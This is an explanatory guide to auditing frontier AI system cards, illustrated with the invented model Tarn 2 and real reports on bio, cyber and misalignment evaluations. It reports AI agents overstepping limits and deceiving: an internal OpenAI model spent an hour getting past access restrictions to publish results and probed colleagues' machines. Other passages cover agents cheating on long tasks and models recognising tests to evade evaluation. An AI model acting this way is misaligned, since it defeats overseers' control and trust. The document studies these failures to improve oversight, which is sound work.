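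Dependence is hard to study from outside because it develops over many conversations. Rauh and colleagues describe a system that becomes a person's trusted partner and then uses that trust to nudge them towards unsafe behaviour. A test that sends the model one message at a time would miss this. A longer simulation could show how the model responds to a lonely or suicidal user, but not how many such users there are.

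Suppose 40 million people use Corvane's app each week and 0.1% of them show signs of unhealthy dependence. That would be 40,000 people, but an outside study of 1,000 typical users would find only one on average. Corvane could search all its conversations for a pattern, as long as it explained how it protected users' privacy. An auditor should therefore look for the company's definition of dependence, the share of users who meet it, any change since the previous model, and what the company does for the people it identifies.

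### Should a release document cover these effects?

There is a reasonable case for leaving these effects out, because much of the harm depends on decisions that other companies make. For example, whether Tarn 2 causes unfair hiring depends on the employer's instructions, what else the employer considers and whether a person checks the result. Reuel and colleagues excluded such uses from their study partly because developers of general models often know too little about them. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) also stresses that detecting effects on society requires looking at the wider systems in which people use AI. A bias score in a system card could therefore give false reassurance.

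A single release may also change little. If most of Tarn 2's users switch from Tarn 1, the effect on employment may be almost the same the day after launch as the day before. A number published for specialists can also mislead other readers. In 2019, Emma Strubell and her colleagues estimated that an unusually demanding automated search for a better model design could emit as much carbon as five cars over their lifetimes. News stories reported this as if it applied to training AI models in general, although the same paper included training runs that emitted as little as 12 kilograms.

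The argument about deployment is strongest for effects on jobs and for bias in a customer's product. It doesn't apply to training energy, data sources or the pay of data workers, which are settled before release. It is also weaker when the developer runs the product itself. OpenAI can't know everything about the companies that build on its models, but it designs ChatGPT and can study how people use it.

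Every developer can say that a single release has only a small effect, and if they all leave the subject out for that reason, no document will cover the total. A company could publish a yearly report on energy, labour and use across all its models, and link to it from each system card. An auditor should accept this as part of the disclosure set. The risk that readers will misunderstand a number is a good reason to explain what it covers, but the story of the 3 watt-hour estimate suggests that withholding the number doesn't prevent misunderstanding.

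The system card would then only need to say what the new model changes. Readers need to know at release if Tarn 2 uses three times as much energy per answer because it reasons for longer, or if Corvane has made its tone warmer and people now talk to it for twice as long.

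## Catastrophic misuse: whether the evidence supports the claim

Developers rarely leave weapons and hacking out of their documents. Their frameworks list both, the EU's Code requires signatories to assess both, and many system cards include pages of test scores. The usual omission is an explanation of how the company got from those scores to its conclusion that the model is safe enough to release.

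A developer can argue for safety in two ways. It can claim that the model can't give an attacker much help, which specialists call an inability claim. Or it can accept that the model might be able to, and claim that its safeguards will keep that help from people who would misuse it. These claims need different evidence, so a reader should first work out which one the developer is making.

### The chain from threat to decision

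Both claims depend on a chain of eight links, from the harm the company is worried about to its decision to release the model. The table follows that chain for Tarn 2, the model from the invented company Corvane. In its system card, Corvane calls the model's biological risk low. The threat scenario and the threshold come from Corvane's safety framework.

| Link | What a reader needs to know | What Corvane published | Mark |
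|---|---|---|---|
| Threat scenario | Who might cause what harm, and with how much skill | Someone with little scientific training tries to make a known pathogen | Present |
| Capability threshold | How much help would be too much | "Significant" help compared with the internet | Partial |
| Test | What the test measures, and how that relates to the scenario | A set of virology questions, with no example | Partial |
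| Result | The score, its margin of error and a comparison | 61% correct | Partial |
| Elicitation | How hard the testers tried to get the model's best performance | Nothing | Missing |
| Safeguard | What stops users from getting dangerous help, and how well it works | Filters, with a note that the test results are confidential | Withheld |
| Remaining risk | What could still go wrong, and how likely that is | "Low" | Partial |
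| Decision | Who decided, and what result would have changed the decision | Nothing | Missing |

The table marks "missing" and "withheld" separately. *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* (Samadi, 2026), a scoring method published on the author's own website, makes the same distinction. Work that a company doesn't report gets little or no credit, while a redaction can get partial credit if the company explains what it withheld and why. Samadi gives the most weight to safeguards and remaining risk because many public safety claims fail in those areas.

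The capability threshold is often vague in the same way as Corvane's. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, most published frameworks use slight variations of the same biological threshold: whether a model, compared with other available resources, can significantly enable people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats. The shared wording helps readers compare companies, but they can't tell what counts as "significantly" unless the company connects it to a test result.

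Test results most easily support a claim that a model can't do a real task when the test is clearly easier than the task. A model that fails the easier test probably can't do the real task, but the company learns much less if the model passes. *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, a critique of the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests for an earlier model, o1-preview, therefore asks whether a test is clearly easier than helping a novice. Readers can ask this about any test that a company uses to support a claim that a model can't do something.

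### A biological example: OpenAI's o3

In 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, started a website that checks this kind of reasoning and announced it in *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*. That June, he reviewed reports by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. His main complaint was that the results often looked strong and the companies usually didn't explain why they indicated safety.

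For example, OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* states that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the evaluations and determined that neither model reached the "High" threshold in any tracked category. OpenAI also said that its models were close to being able to give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, which would cross that threshold. It reported four tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. On three of them, o3 matched or beat human experts. On the fourth, o3 did so well that OpenAI described the test as approaching saturation, the point at which it can no longer distinguish between strong models.

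OpenAI gave a threat scenario, a threshold, tests and results, which are most of the early steps in the argument. It didn't say how it concluded that o3 was just below the threshold instead of just above it, or what scores would have changed its mind. If a model can match experts on these tests and still be judged below the threshold, that judgment must depend on something other than the scores, and the reader needs to know what.

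OpenAI may well have had a good answer. For instance, it could have argued that answering written questions is much easier than working in a laboratory. But then it would have had to say what evidence would show that a model had crossed the threshold.

Google DeepMind said that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not yet consistently or completely get users through the main bottlenecks, but it reported results from only six multiple-choice tests and didn't compare them with human experts' scores. Anthropic gave thresholds for many of its tests, but mostly didn't explain what the thresholds meant or which tests its conclusion depended on.

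A numerical threshold can be confusing too. In one of Anthropic's trials for Claude Opus 4, people planned how to acquire a bioweapon, with or without the model's help. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) point out that participants with only the internet scored 25%, while one threshold for concern was five times that. A threshold of 125% would make sense if scores could go above 100%, but Anthropic's card didn't give the range.

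### A cyber example: deep research and Gemini 2.5 Pro

OpenAI's deep research system searches the internet and analyses what it finds over many steps. It runs on an early version of o3, according to the *Deep Research System Card* (2025). Stein-Perlman compared deep research's results with OpenAI's general argument that its models lacked dangerous hacking abilities. OpenAI argued that the models couldn't do well enough on professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, which are security exercises with a hidden piece of text to find, and couldn't get through realistic simulated networks without being given code that solved them.

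Deep research solved 70% of the professional capture-the-flag challenges without using the internet. OpenAI didn't say what score would have been enough to indicate danger, so a reader can't tell why 70% was reassuring. Perhaps the simulated networks mattered much more. If so, OpenAI should have said that the capture-the-flag score had little influence on the decision.

The condition about solver code also makes the threat scenario important. If OpenAI was worried about a model attacking a network alone, it makes sense to give no credit for success with supplied code. If it was worried about a skilled criminal using the model as an assistant, the criminal might be able to write some of that code. (OpenAI no longer claims that its strongest model lacks dangerous hacking abilities, since it rates GPT-6 Astra at its top cyber level.)

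Google DeepMind's cyber claim for Gemini 2.5 Pro was somewhat better supported. It said the model still struggled with most of its hard challenges, which the company considered representative of real situations. It also disclosed that the model had passed an early warning threshold, meaning a revision within months might reach the critical level. This gave readers reason not to assume the conclusion would hold for later versions. Stein-Perlman thought that the tests seemed good, but that the company gave neither the safety threshold nor a human comparison, and that better elicitation might have shown the model was already dangerous.

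Elicitation can greatly change a result. Google DeepMind originally reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research skills, with one attempt per task. It later recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. Retries also matter for hacking, because an attacker may need to succeed only once. If Tarn 2 breaks into a test network on 15% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, someone who can try eight times has about a 73% chance of getting in (1 − 0.85⁸). Corvane should therefore report how many attempts it allowed and whether an attacker could make more.

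### What biological tests can show

Ho and Berg reviewed the biological evaluations of eight AI companies in June 2025. Benchmarks, which they define as closed questions with automatic grading, made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Models had quickly reached expert scores on most of the public benchmarks. Ho and Berg thought the most informative was the Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, because it covers practical laboratory problems that are hard to look up. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

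A low score on such tests is reassuring, but Ho and Berg consider a high one "highly ambiguous". Sceptics of AI-enabled bioweapons argue that the hard parts are physical, because people need manual skills learned by practice and well-equipped laboratories that are expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. Written tests barely address either. Ho and Berg think the sceptics may overstate the importance of manual skill, and note that many people already have access to laboratories.

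They conclude that the tests don't provide strong evidence that AI can enable amateurs to make bioweapons, but do make the risk plausible. They therefore think Anthropic was largely justified in adding stronger protections to Claude Opus 4. Ambiguous results can support a precaution like this, but not a claim that a model lacks the capability.

The best public evidence about manual laboratory work comes from a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory. They worked without human guidance on five tasks that represented the skills needed to produce a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading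 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers about biology.

The main measure was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is one person and could easily be due to chance.

Other results suggest AI helped somewhat. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Participants with AI also tended to get further through the steps of each task. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in an analysis they added afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with a slight disadvantage, no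 effect or a large benefit.

The trial was too small for such low success rates. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. At the rates they saw, they would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The trial still shows why a company can't treat an expert-level benchmark score as a measure of what a novice will achieve. Models often gave participants wrong genetic sequences and materials, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

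However, a developer can't cite the trial as proof that its current model is safe. The models were from mid-2025, participants had only four hours of training in using them, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to the model. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be appropriate as a worst-case estimate. The trial also didn't require participants to acquire materials or set up a laboratory, so it doesn't settle the sceptics' argument about equipment.

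Newer models can also work with specialised biological software. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that the combination may have abilities that don't show up when developers test the model or the software alone. If Corvane sells Tarn 2 with access to such software, a test of the model alone doesn't cover the whole product.

### How three reports compared with a reporting standard

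Stein-Perlman relied on his own judgement of what a good explanation would contain. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) turned similar concerns into a checklist for chemical and biological benchmarks, after consulting 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups: the threat, how the test was built and scored, elicitation, the model's performance, the comparison with humans or another baseline, and the interpretation. Each criterion earns one point, half a point or nothing.

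The criteria on interpretation are the most useful for finding where the evidence fails to support the claim. McCaslin and colleagues ask companies to state which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability, and whether they chose those scores before running the test. In their hypothetical example, a company registers in advance that a score below 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert troubleshooting ability. A higher score would be only weak evidence that the model has the ability, and the company would test further. The explanation takes a short paragraph and reveals nothing about how to make a weapon.

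In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared three reports with the standard: OpenAI's for o3, Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three came out between April and June 2025, before the standard existed, and were among the most detailed available.

The o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one benchmark, but only 8 of 22 for another. The Claude report met at most 11 of 23 for any benchmark, and the Gemini report at most 5 of 19. When Reed and colleagues took the best example of each criterion from the three reports, they found that the companies together had at least partly met 16 of 23 criteria and fully met 8. So each company could improve its reports a good deal by copying the others.

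No report met the remaining seven criteria. Reed and colleagues drew particular attention to three gaps:

- an example question from each benchmark;
- full details of elicitation;
- the specific results that would have led the company to a different conclusion.

Reed and colleagues also showed how such gaps can affect a reader's judgement. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models, which made the results look like modest progress. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, the model was ahead of the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly level with them on the others. The comparison is imperfect because the experts took a harder version of the virology test than the model did.

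The format of a test can also hide a difference between models. OpenAI used a single-answer version of the virology test, on which o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio later tested both models on a harder version, which asks for every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. OpenAI could hardly have followed SecureBio's recommendation to use the harder version, because it was published after OpenAI's report. A reader who sees two models with the same score should check whether the test was too easy to show a difference between them.

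Reed and colleagues sent their assessments to the companies for comment, but their scores depend partly on judgement, and all three had helped write the standard. They thought reporting had generally become more detailed over time, so the 2025 scores may not apply to a 2026 card. STREAM also covers only the reporting, so a company could get full marks for a clear account of a bad test.

STREAM also gives credit only for information in the model report. If a company publishes the experts' scores in its risk report but not in its model report, it fails the criterion, even though it has not omitted the scores in the sense used here. An auditor should therefore use the 28 criteria as a list of things to search for across the disclosure set.

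### When the case rests on safeguards

The argument changed in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make such weapons. Within months, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had also said that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological abilities. For these models, readers now had to judge whether the company's safeguards were good enough, rather than whether it had proved that the model lacked the ability.

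A safeguard claim has to cover two routes to misuse. An attacker might get dangerous help through the company's product. Companies mainly try to prevent this with classifiers, which are programs that detect and block dangerous requests or answers. An attacker might also steal the model's weights and run a copy without the classifiers. A company that describes only its classifiers has addressed only the first route, so it should also say which attackers its security can stop. Anthropic, for example, claimed protection against organised criminals, but its standard did not cover insiders who had, or could request, access to the systems that process the weights.

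GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends that companies report how easily people can bypass their safeguards and what the model can do when they succeed. It recommends reporting results for each major form in which a company offers the model, since the safeguards may differ between them. It also recommends reporting the share of harmless requests that the safeguards block by mistake, because a model that refused every question about biology would get a perfect safety score but be useless to a medical student.

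Safeguards vary widely between models. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* tested 52 models on 542 questions, some dangerous and some harmless, written by 15 experts. The least cautious model refused under 10% of the dangerous questions, and the most cautious refused almost all of them. The best model with public weights refused less than half.

The results also changed while SecureBio was finishing the work. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of dangerous questions rose by almost 30% over three months, after Google added a new layer of blocking. GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 became less cautious, while Claude Opus 4.8 hardly changed. A refusal rate in a system card is therefore good evidence only of how the model behaved on the date of the test, and an auditor should check whether the company has promised to repeat the test.

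BioTIER doesn't yet cover jailbreaks, which are ways of wording or disguising a request to get past safeguards. A model could refuse every direct question in the test and still answer a determined attacker who uses a jailbreak. To check a claim about safeguards, a reader should look for tests in which skilled people tried to get past them, and which report how long those people had and how often they succeeded.

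A company might argue that imperfect safeguards are enough because attackers can already use a capable model with public weights. SecureBio estimates that such models are only about four months behind closed ones. The argument is a legitimate one about remaining risk, but the company should name the public model it has in mind and show that its own model adds little risk beyond it. Four months may be a long lead if the newer model has just gained an important capability.

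### Results with and without safeguards

Developers need to test the model without its safeguards to find out what an attacker could get from it if the protections failed or someone stole the weights. They also need to test it with the safeguards on to find out how likely the protections are to hold in the product people use.

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, demonstrated the difference with four models that are now old. They couldn't get versions of the models without safeguards, so they measured knowledge with chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger a refusal. They then rewrote the questions as realistic dangerous requests and recorded how often each model complied.

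| Model | Correct answers to the chemistry questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

Readers need both the knowledge scores and the compliance rates to see that o1's safety depended much more on its refusals, so a successful jailbreak or a theft of its weights would matter more. GPT-4o and o1 look equally dangerous on knowledge alone, and o1 looks similar to the two weaker models on compliance alone. Bowen and colleagues sorted the models using cut-offs of 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance, but stressed that these were arbitrary.

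Mixing the two kinds of result can make a model look less capable than it is. Suppose Corvane repeats its virology test after adding filters, and Tarn 2 now refuses 40% of the questions but still gets 61% of the rest right. If Corvane counts each refusal as a wrong answer, the score falls to about 37%, even though the model's knowledge hasn't changed. A reader who sees a score drop between two releases should look for the refusal rate before concluding that the new model is weaker.

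In its assessment of an unreleased OpenAI model, SecureBio looked separately at the questions that models did not refuse. This is better than counting refusals as errors, but it doesn't fully replace a test without safeguards. Models are more likely to refuse the most dangerous questions, so the remaining questions may not represent what an attacker would want to know.

The distinction also matters to governments. SecureBio's *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment* describes how officials improvised when Anthropic released its Fable model to the public, amid fears that people could bypass its safeguards and use its hacking abilities. Nobody could have judged how much damage a bypass might do from the safeguarded model's results alone.

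### What can be published without helping an attacker

The risk of helping an attacker is a good reason to withhold some biological detail, but Ho and Berg note that companies also omit details that seem unlikely to help anyone cause harm, such as the range of possible scores on a test.

Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) is a good guide to what is reasonable to publish, because it reflects preliminary thinking among the Forum's member developers. It proposes that companies publish the research question, the general method, the models tested, the main findings, the human comparison and the study's limits. It also proposes that they publish one example question from a private benchmark, with anything hazardous removed. Full threat scenarios and detailed methods would go only to trusted experts, and specific weaknesses in a model only to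 those who need to know.

Applied to Tarn 2, the division might look like this:

| Link | What Corvane can publish | What it can reasonably keep back |
|---|---|---|
| Threat scenario | The kind of attacker and the broad type of weapon | The full scenario |
| Test | The number and format of questions, with one redacted example | The other questions |
| Result | The overall score, the margin of error and the experts' score | Answers that would be useful to an attacker |
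| Elicitation | The hours spent, the number of attempts and whether the model had tools | The exact prompts and training methods |
| Safeguard | How often skilled testers got through, and how long it took them | The methods that worked |
| Decision | The result that would have delayed the release | Private details of individual staff |

The Forum allows exceptions that depend on the test's result. If a test reveals a serious weakness that the company hasn't fixed, even naming the model might be dangerous. The Forum reports that some experts want companies to disclose more when they claim that a model lacks a capability, because outsiders need the detail to check the claim and a test that the model failed is less useful to an attacker. When a model has crossed a threshold, a company has more reason to publish only the general level of risk.

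The main disagreement is about how much interpretation of the results to publish. The Forum would share detailed interpretation only with trusted experts, while McCaslin and colleagues want companies to publish the scores that would change their conclusions. McCaslin and colleagues have the better case when the information is a simple cut-off. Knowing that Corvane would have delayed Tarn 2 if it had scored 80% on a private virology test wouldn't help anyone make a pathogen, and without the cut-off readers can't tell whether any score would have stopped the release.

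The Forum says that many experts favour publishing elicitation methods, but that there wasn't enough agreement to recommend it. It suggests giving the number of hours spent on elicitation or the general approach instead.

For details that really are too sensitive to publish, McCaslin and colleagues propose that the company show them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include that body's statement in the report. In the statement, the body should say what it saw and whether it agreed with the company's conclusion. SecureBio goes further where disclosure is appropriate and publishes its own assessment alongside the company's report, so that the company can't present SecureBio's findings out of context. If Corvane had its filter tests reviewed this way, an auditor could keep the mark "withheld" in the safeguard row and add the outside body's verdict beside it.

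## Autonomy, misalignment and use inside the company

In misuse, a person supplies the harmful aim, but a model can also cause harm that nobody asked for. Autonomy risk comes from a model's ability to work for long periods without a person directing each step, which gives it more chances to do damage before anyone notices. Misalignment means that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. Suppose a customer asks Corvane's Tarn 2 to speed up a slow database. If the model is misaligned but can only write a reply, the customer gets bad advice and may spot it. If it can also work overnight with the customer's passwords, it might delete most of the records, because a smaller database is faster.

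A reader therefore needs evidence about what the model can do alone and what it tends to do. OpenAI combines the two in the loss-of-control tiers of its governance framework. A first-tier model reliably completes well-defined coding tasks and deceives people only in narrow, heavily prompted situations. A second-tier model handles complex projects about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade detection by a variety of evaluation methods. OpenAI doesn't explain in its table of tiers how it would classify a model that does expert work but deceives clumsily. A clean test result also doesn't show by itself that a model is below the second tier, because a second-tier model can evade tests.

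### What to look for in the card

| Subject | Autonomy | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks tested | How long they would take a skilled person, and what kinds of work they cover | Whether they include hard tasks that tempt the model to cut corners |
| Tools | Which tools the model had, and whether customers get the same ones | What the model could have damaged or disclosed |
| Long runs | How the success rate changes as tasks get longer | Whether the model still follows its first instructions hours later |
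| Known failures | Where it gets stuck or needs help | What it did without permission, how often, and whether it hid this |
| Limits of the tests | How much more it might do with better tools or more attempts | How often it seemed to recognise a test |

The type of task matters as much as its length. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), when progress was easy to verify, AI agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. In one benchmark, they recreated complex programs without seeing the source code. They were significantly weaker on problems that required strategic judgement, stealth or an understanding of an adversary. If Corvane writes that Tarn 2 can do "two-day tasks", a reader should check whether these were all software projects with automatic scoring.

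METR also found that agents had cheated in some apparently successful runs on long tasks. Such runs make the model look more capable than it is and are also evidence of misalignment. The developer should report whether anyone inspected the successful runs and what they found.

Short tests can easily miss a problem that appears in long runs. If Tarn 2 has a 0.1% chance of doing something unauthorised at each step, and the steps are independent, it will do so in about 2% of 20-step tests but 86% of 2,000-step jobs. The chance per step may also rise as a run goes on. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs, and that each action could look acceptable while the whole sequence led to something nobody would have approved. A reader should check whether the testers judged complete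 runs or only single actions.

METR rates known failures on two scales: how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended, and what it did to avoid detection. A reader can apply both to the incidents in any card. Suppose Tarn 2 deletes a folder that the user told it to leave alone. If it reports this at once, the user can restore a backup and be more careful next time. The same loss is much more serious if Tarn 2 claims that the folder never existed.

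### When a model may recognise the test

A model may behave well in a test because it recognises that it is being tested (evaluation awareness). This possibility was central to METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. Sabotage here means misaligned actions by the model that would substantially enable a catastrophe.

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* has a section on evaluation awareness and realism, as part of a broader argument that the model could not undermine its own alignment assessment. METR saw an unredacted version and thought it generally presented the evidence clearly. Its main disagreement was about how sensitive the assessment was. METR thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the results, and it knew of some low-severity misaligned behaviour that the assessment had missed. For both reasons, it thought there might be more such behaviour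 that nobody had yet found.

Suppose, for illustration, that Tarn 2 would misbehave in 2% of real tasks and Corvane runs 300 tests. If the model never recognises a test, the chance that Corvane sees no misbehaviour is about 0.2%. If it recognises 90% of the tests and behaves perfectly in those, only the other 30 are informative, and the chance rises to about 55%. A result of no misbehaviour in 300 tests could therefore be strong or weak evidence that misbehaviour is rare, depending on how many tests the model recognised. Corvane should report how often Tarn 2 seemed to recognise a test and whether it behaved differently when it did. Some doubt would remain, because the model might have recognised other tests without showing it.

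METR still agreed with Anthropic that the overall risk was "very low but not negligible", but its confidence was partly based on Opus 4.6 having already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. A reader on launch day doesn't have that evidence, and outsiders may never have it for a model that only the company's staff use.

Critics made a similar argument about Claude Mythos, which Anthropic called its best-aligned model to date. thezvi's review of the card quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, as saying that Anthropic could truthfully claim only new high scores on its alignment benchmarks. Yudkowsky compared the model to a brilliant candidate in imperial China's civil service exams, who would write excellent essays on Confucian ethics whatever he believed. Drake Thomas of Anthropic replied to another critic that the card had made it fairly clear that such methods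 would not be good enough for a superintelligent AI, though his own drafts had been blunter.

thezvi took a position between them. He thought it would be very difficult for a model to hide a severe problem from so many different tests, but that a model could get through them all with fairly simple strategies if it happened to learn them in training. He was confident that Anthropic was right about Mythos, though less confident than Anthropic was. He also noticed that Anthropic was often careful to describe aligned behaviour it had observed, without claiming that the model itself was aligned. A reader can check whether a company is equally careful in its launch post.

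### METR's assessment of four companies

METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, drew on access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and on private information about how the companies used them. METR judged it plausible that AI agents inside these companies could have started a small "rogue deployment", in which agents keep working without anyone at the company knowing or approving, and that they had a motive to do so. METR concluded that the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it running if the company had made a serious effort to shut it down.

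METR judged whether agents would attempt harmful actions by collecting incidents from system cards, the companies' private reports and its own tests. It also considered what behaviour the companies' training rewarded, and what happened when the companies tried to provoke bad behaviour. It put little weight on benchmarks of how a model tends to behave, or on artificial demonstrations of misalignment. That choice should make readers cautious about a system card whose alignment section consists mostly of such scores.

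METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to finish it. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no case in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. Its reassurance about large rogue deployments depends on the agents' limited abilities, so it may not hold as models improve. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. An auditor of a model released that autumn shouldn't treat METR's report as evidence that the new model is safe.

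METR thinks that periodically assessing a whole company is a much more promising way to assess misalignment risk than assessing one model at its public release. By then, the company's staff may have been using the model for months.

### Internal use as a gap in scope

Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. That definition excludes a publicly sold model that also helps write the company's training code. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, therefore include any model that does certain sensitive tasks inside the company, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure. Their definition is better for an audit because the risk comes from what the model can reach inside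 the company, whether or not outsiders can buy it.

Tests of the public product may not apply to internal use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains that staff often use "helpful-only" versions, which companies train to comply with any request. An internal model may also be able to read private code, start training runs and direct other AI systems. If Corvane tests Tarn 2 as customers would use it, but its engineers use a version with fewer restrictions and more access, the card covers only part of how people use the model.

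Companies can use a model for some time before outsiders know it exists. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues report in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Claude Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the company announced it. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report didn't cover the model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that the report's claims apply only to Opus 4.6 and less capable models. Anthropic published changes to its risk report alongside the Mythos card, so readers had something to examine from the announcement onwards. METR also thought Anthropic's argument missed the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it, which matters for internal use.

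OpenAI's governance framework covers released models and, "in some cases", risks from internal models circumventing oversight. It doesn't specify which cases. The wording seems to leave out other internal risks, such as an employee misusing an unrestricted model. OpenAI says its older Preparedness Framework may go further than the law requires, so an auditor should check that document before recording an omission. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, written after the July 2026 incident involving the company Hugging Face, accepts that the risks of internal development and testing grow as models become more capable, which makes a vague limit on internal coverage harder to justify.

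### Questions about internal use, applied to OpenAI's pause

An auditor should ask when internal use began, what permissions the model had, and whether the company assessed the risks first. The first question may need several dates. Kwon and Casper note that a model can move gradually from experiment to everyday use, so Corvane should give the day employees first tried Tarn 2, the day it first changed the company's code, and the day it became widely available to staff. The model may also change during this period. If Corvane assesses Tarn 2 in January and then trains it further every day in February, the assessment may be out of date by March.

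In a July 2026 post, OpenAI disclosed that it had earlier given some staff access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI paused access after the model did things that its existing pre-deployment tests had not caught. In one case, the model was supposed to post its results only to an internal Slack channel. It spent about an hour getting past restrictions on outside access, then posted them to a public page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Earlier models had given up when they met such restrictions.

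The episode also had effects outside the company. The results concerned a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants had already seen it, and six successive record-setting entries cited it. One of these came from Claude Opus 4.7, a competitor's model that another company was evaluating at the time.

OpenAI then built new tests from the failures, trained the model to follow instructions better over long runs, added monitoring of complete runs and restored limited access.

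| Question | What OpenAI disclosed | What the post leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| When did internal use begin? | It had announced a mathematical result by the model about two months before the post, and had restored access "several weeks" before it | The dates of first use, the pause and the return |
| With what permissions? | Use was limited and monitored, with restrictions on outside access | How many staff used the model, and what data and systems it could reach |
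| Did a risk assessment come first? | Its existing tests had missed the failures | Which tests it had run on this model, what they found and who approved its use |

OpenAI may answer some of these questions in other documents. It also deserves credit for publishing embarrassing incidents involving a model that outsiders couldn't use. It mainly argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so a company should start with limited, monitored use and be ready to stop. The case supports this, since monitored use revealed the problem. The internal trial was therefore an important safety test, and readers should expect the eventual system card to include its results.

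Some of the results in the post are hard to assess. OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations with the new safeguards and reported that they caught "considerably more" misaligned actions, but it gave no numbers. It judged all the actions the safeguards missed to be low-severity and described three of them. In one, the model, without a good reason, explored its user's other machines and tried unsuccessfully to get into other employees' machines. Some readers may not consider that minor, and they can dispute the rating because OpenAI described what happened.

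### What governments and the public receive

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a company doesn't have to publish a transparency report for a model that only its staff use. The company must still explain in its published framework how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also describe how it reviews its assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to use a model "extensively" inside the company. Kwon and Casper point out that the law doesn't define "extensively".

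Large developers must also send summaries of their internal-use risk assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. The summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law, so a company with no public assessment may still have sent the state a summary of one. Kwon and Casper add that the office gets no underlying test data and has no independent way to verify what a company tells it.

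Companies must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days, including those from internal use, but the definition is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI's GitHub episode may well have met neither definition. These reports are exempt from the public records law.

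New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, has similar provisions. It will require confidential quarterly summaries and give companies 72 hours to report most critical incidents. Large developers will also have to register with the state. Officials will learn from this which companies to watch, but not which models those companies use internally.

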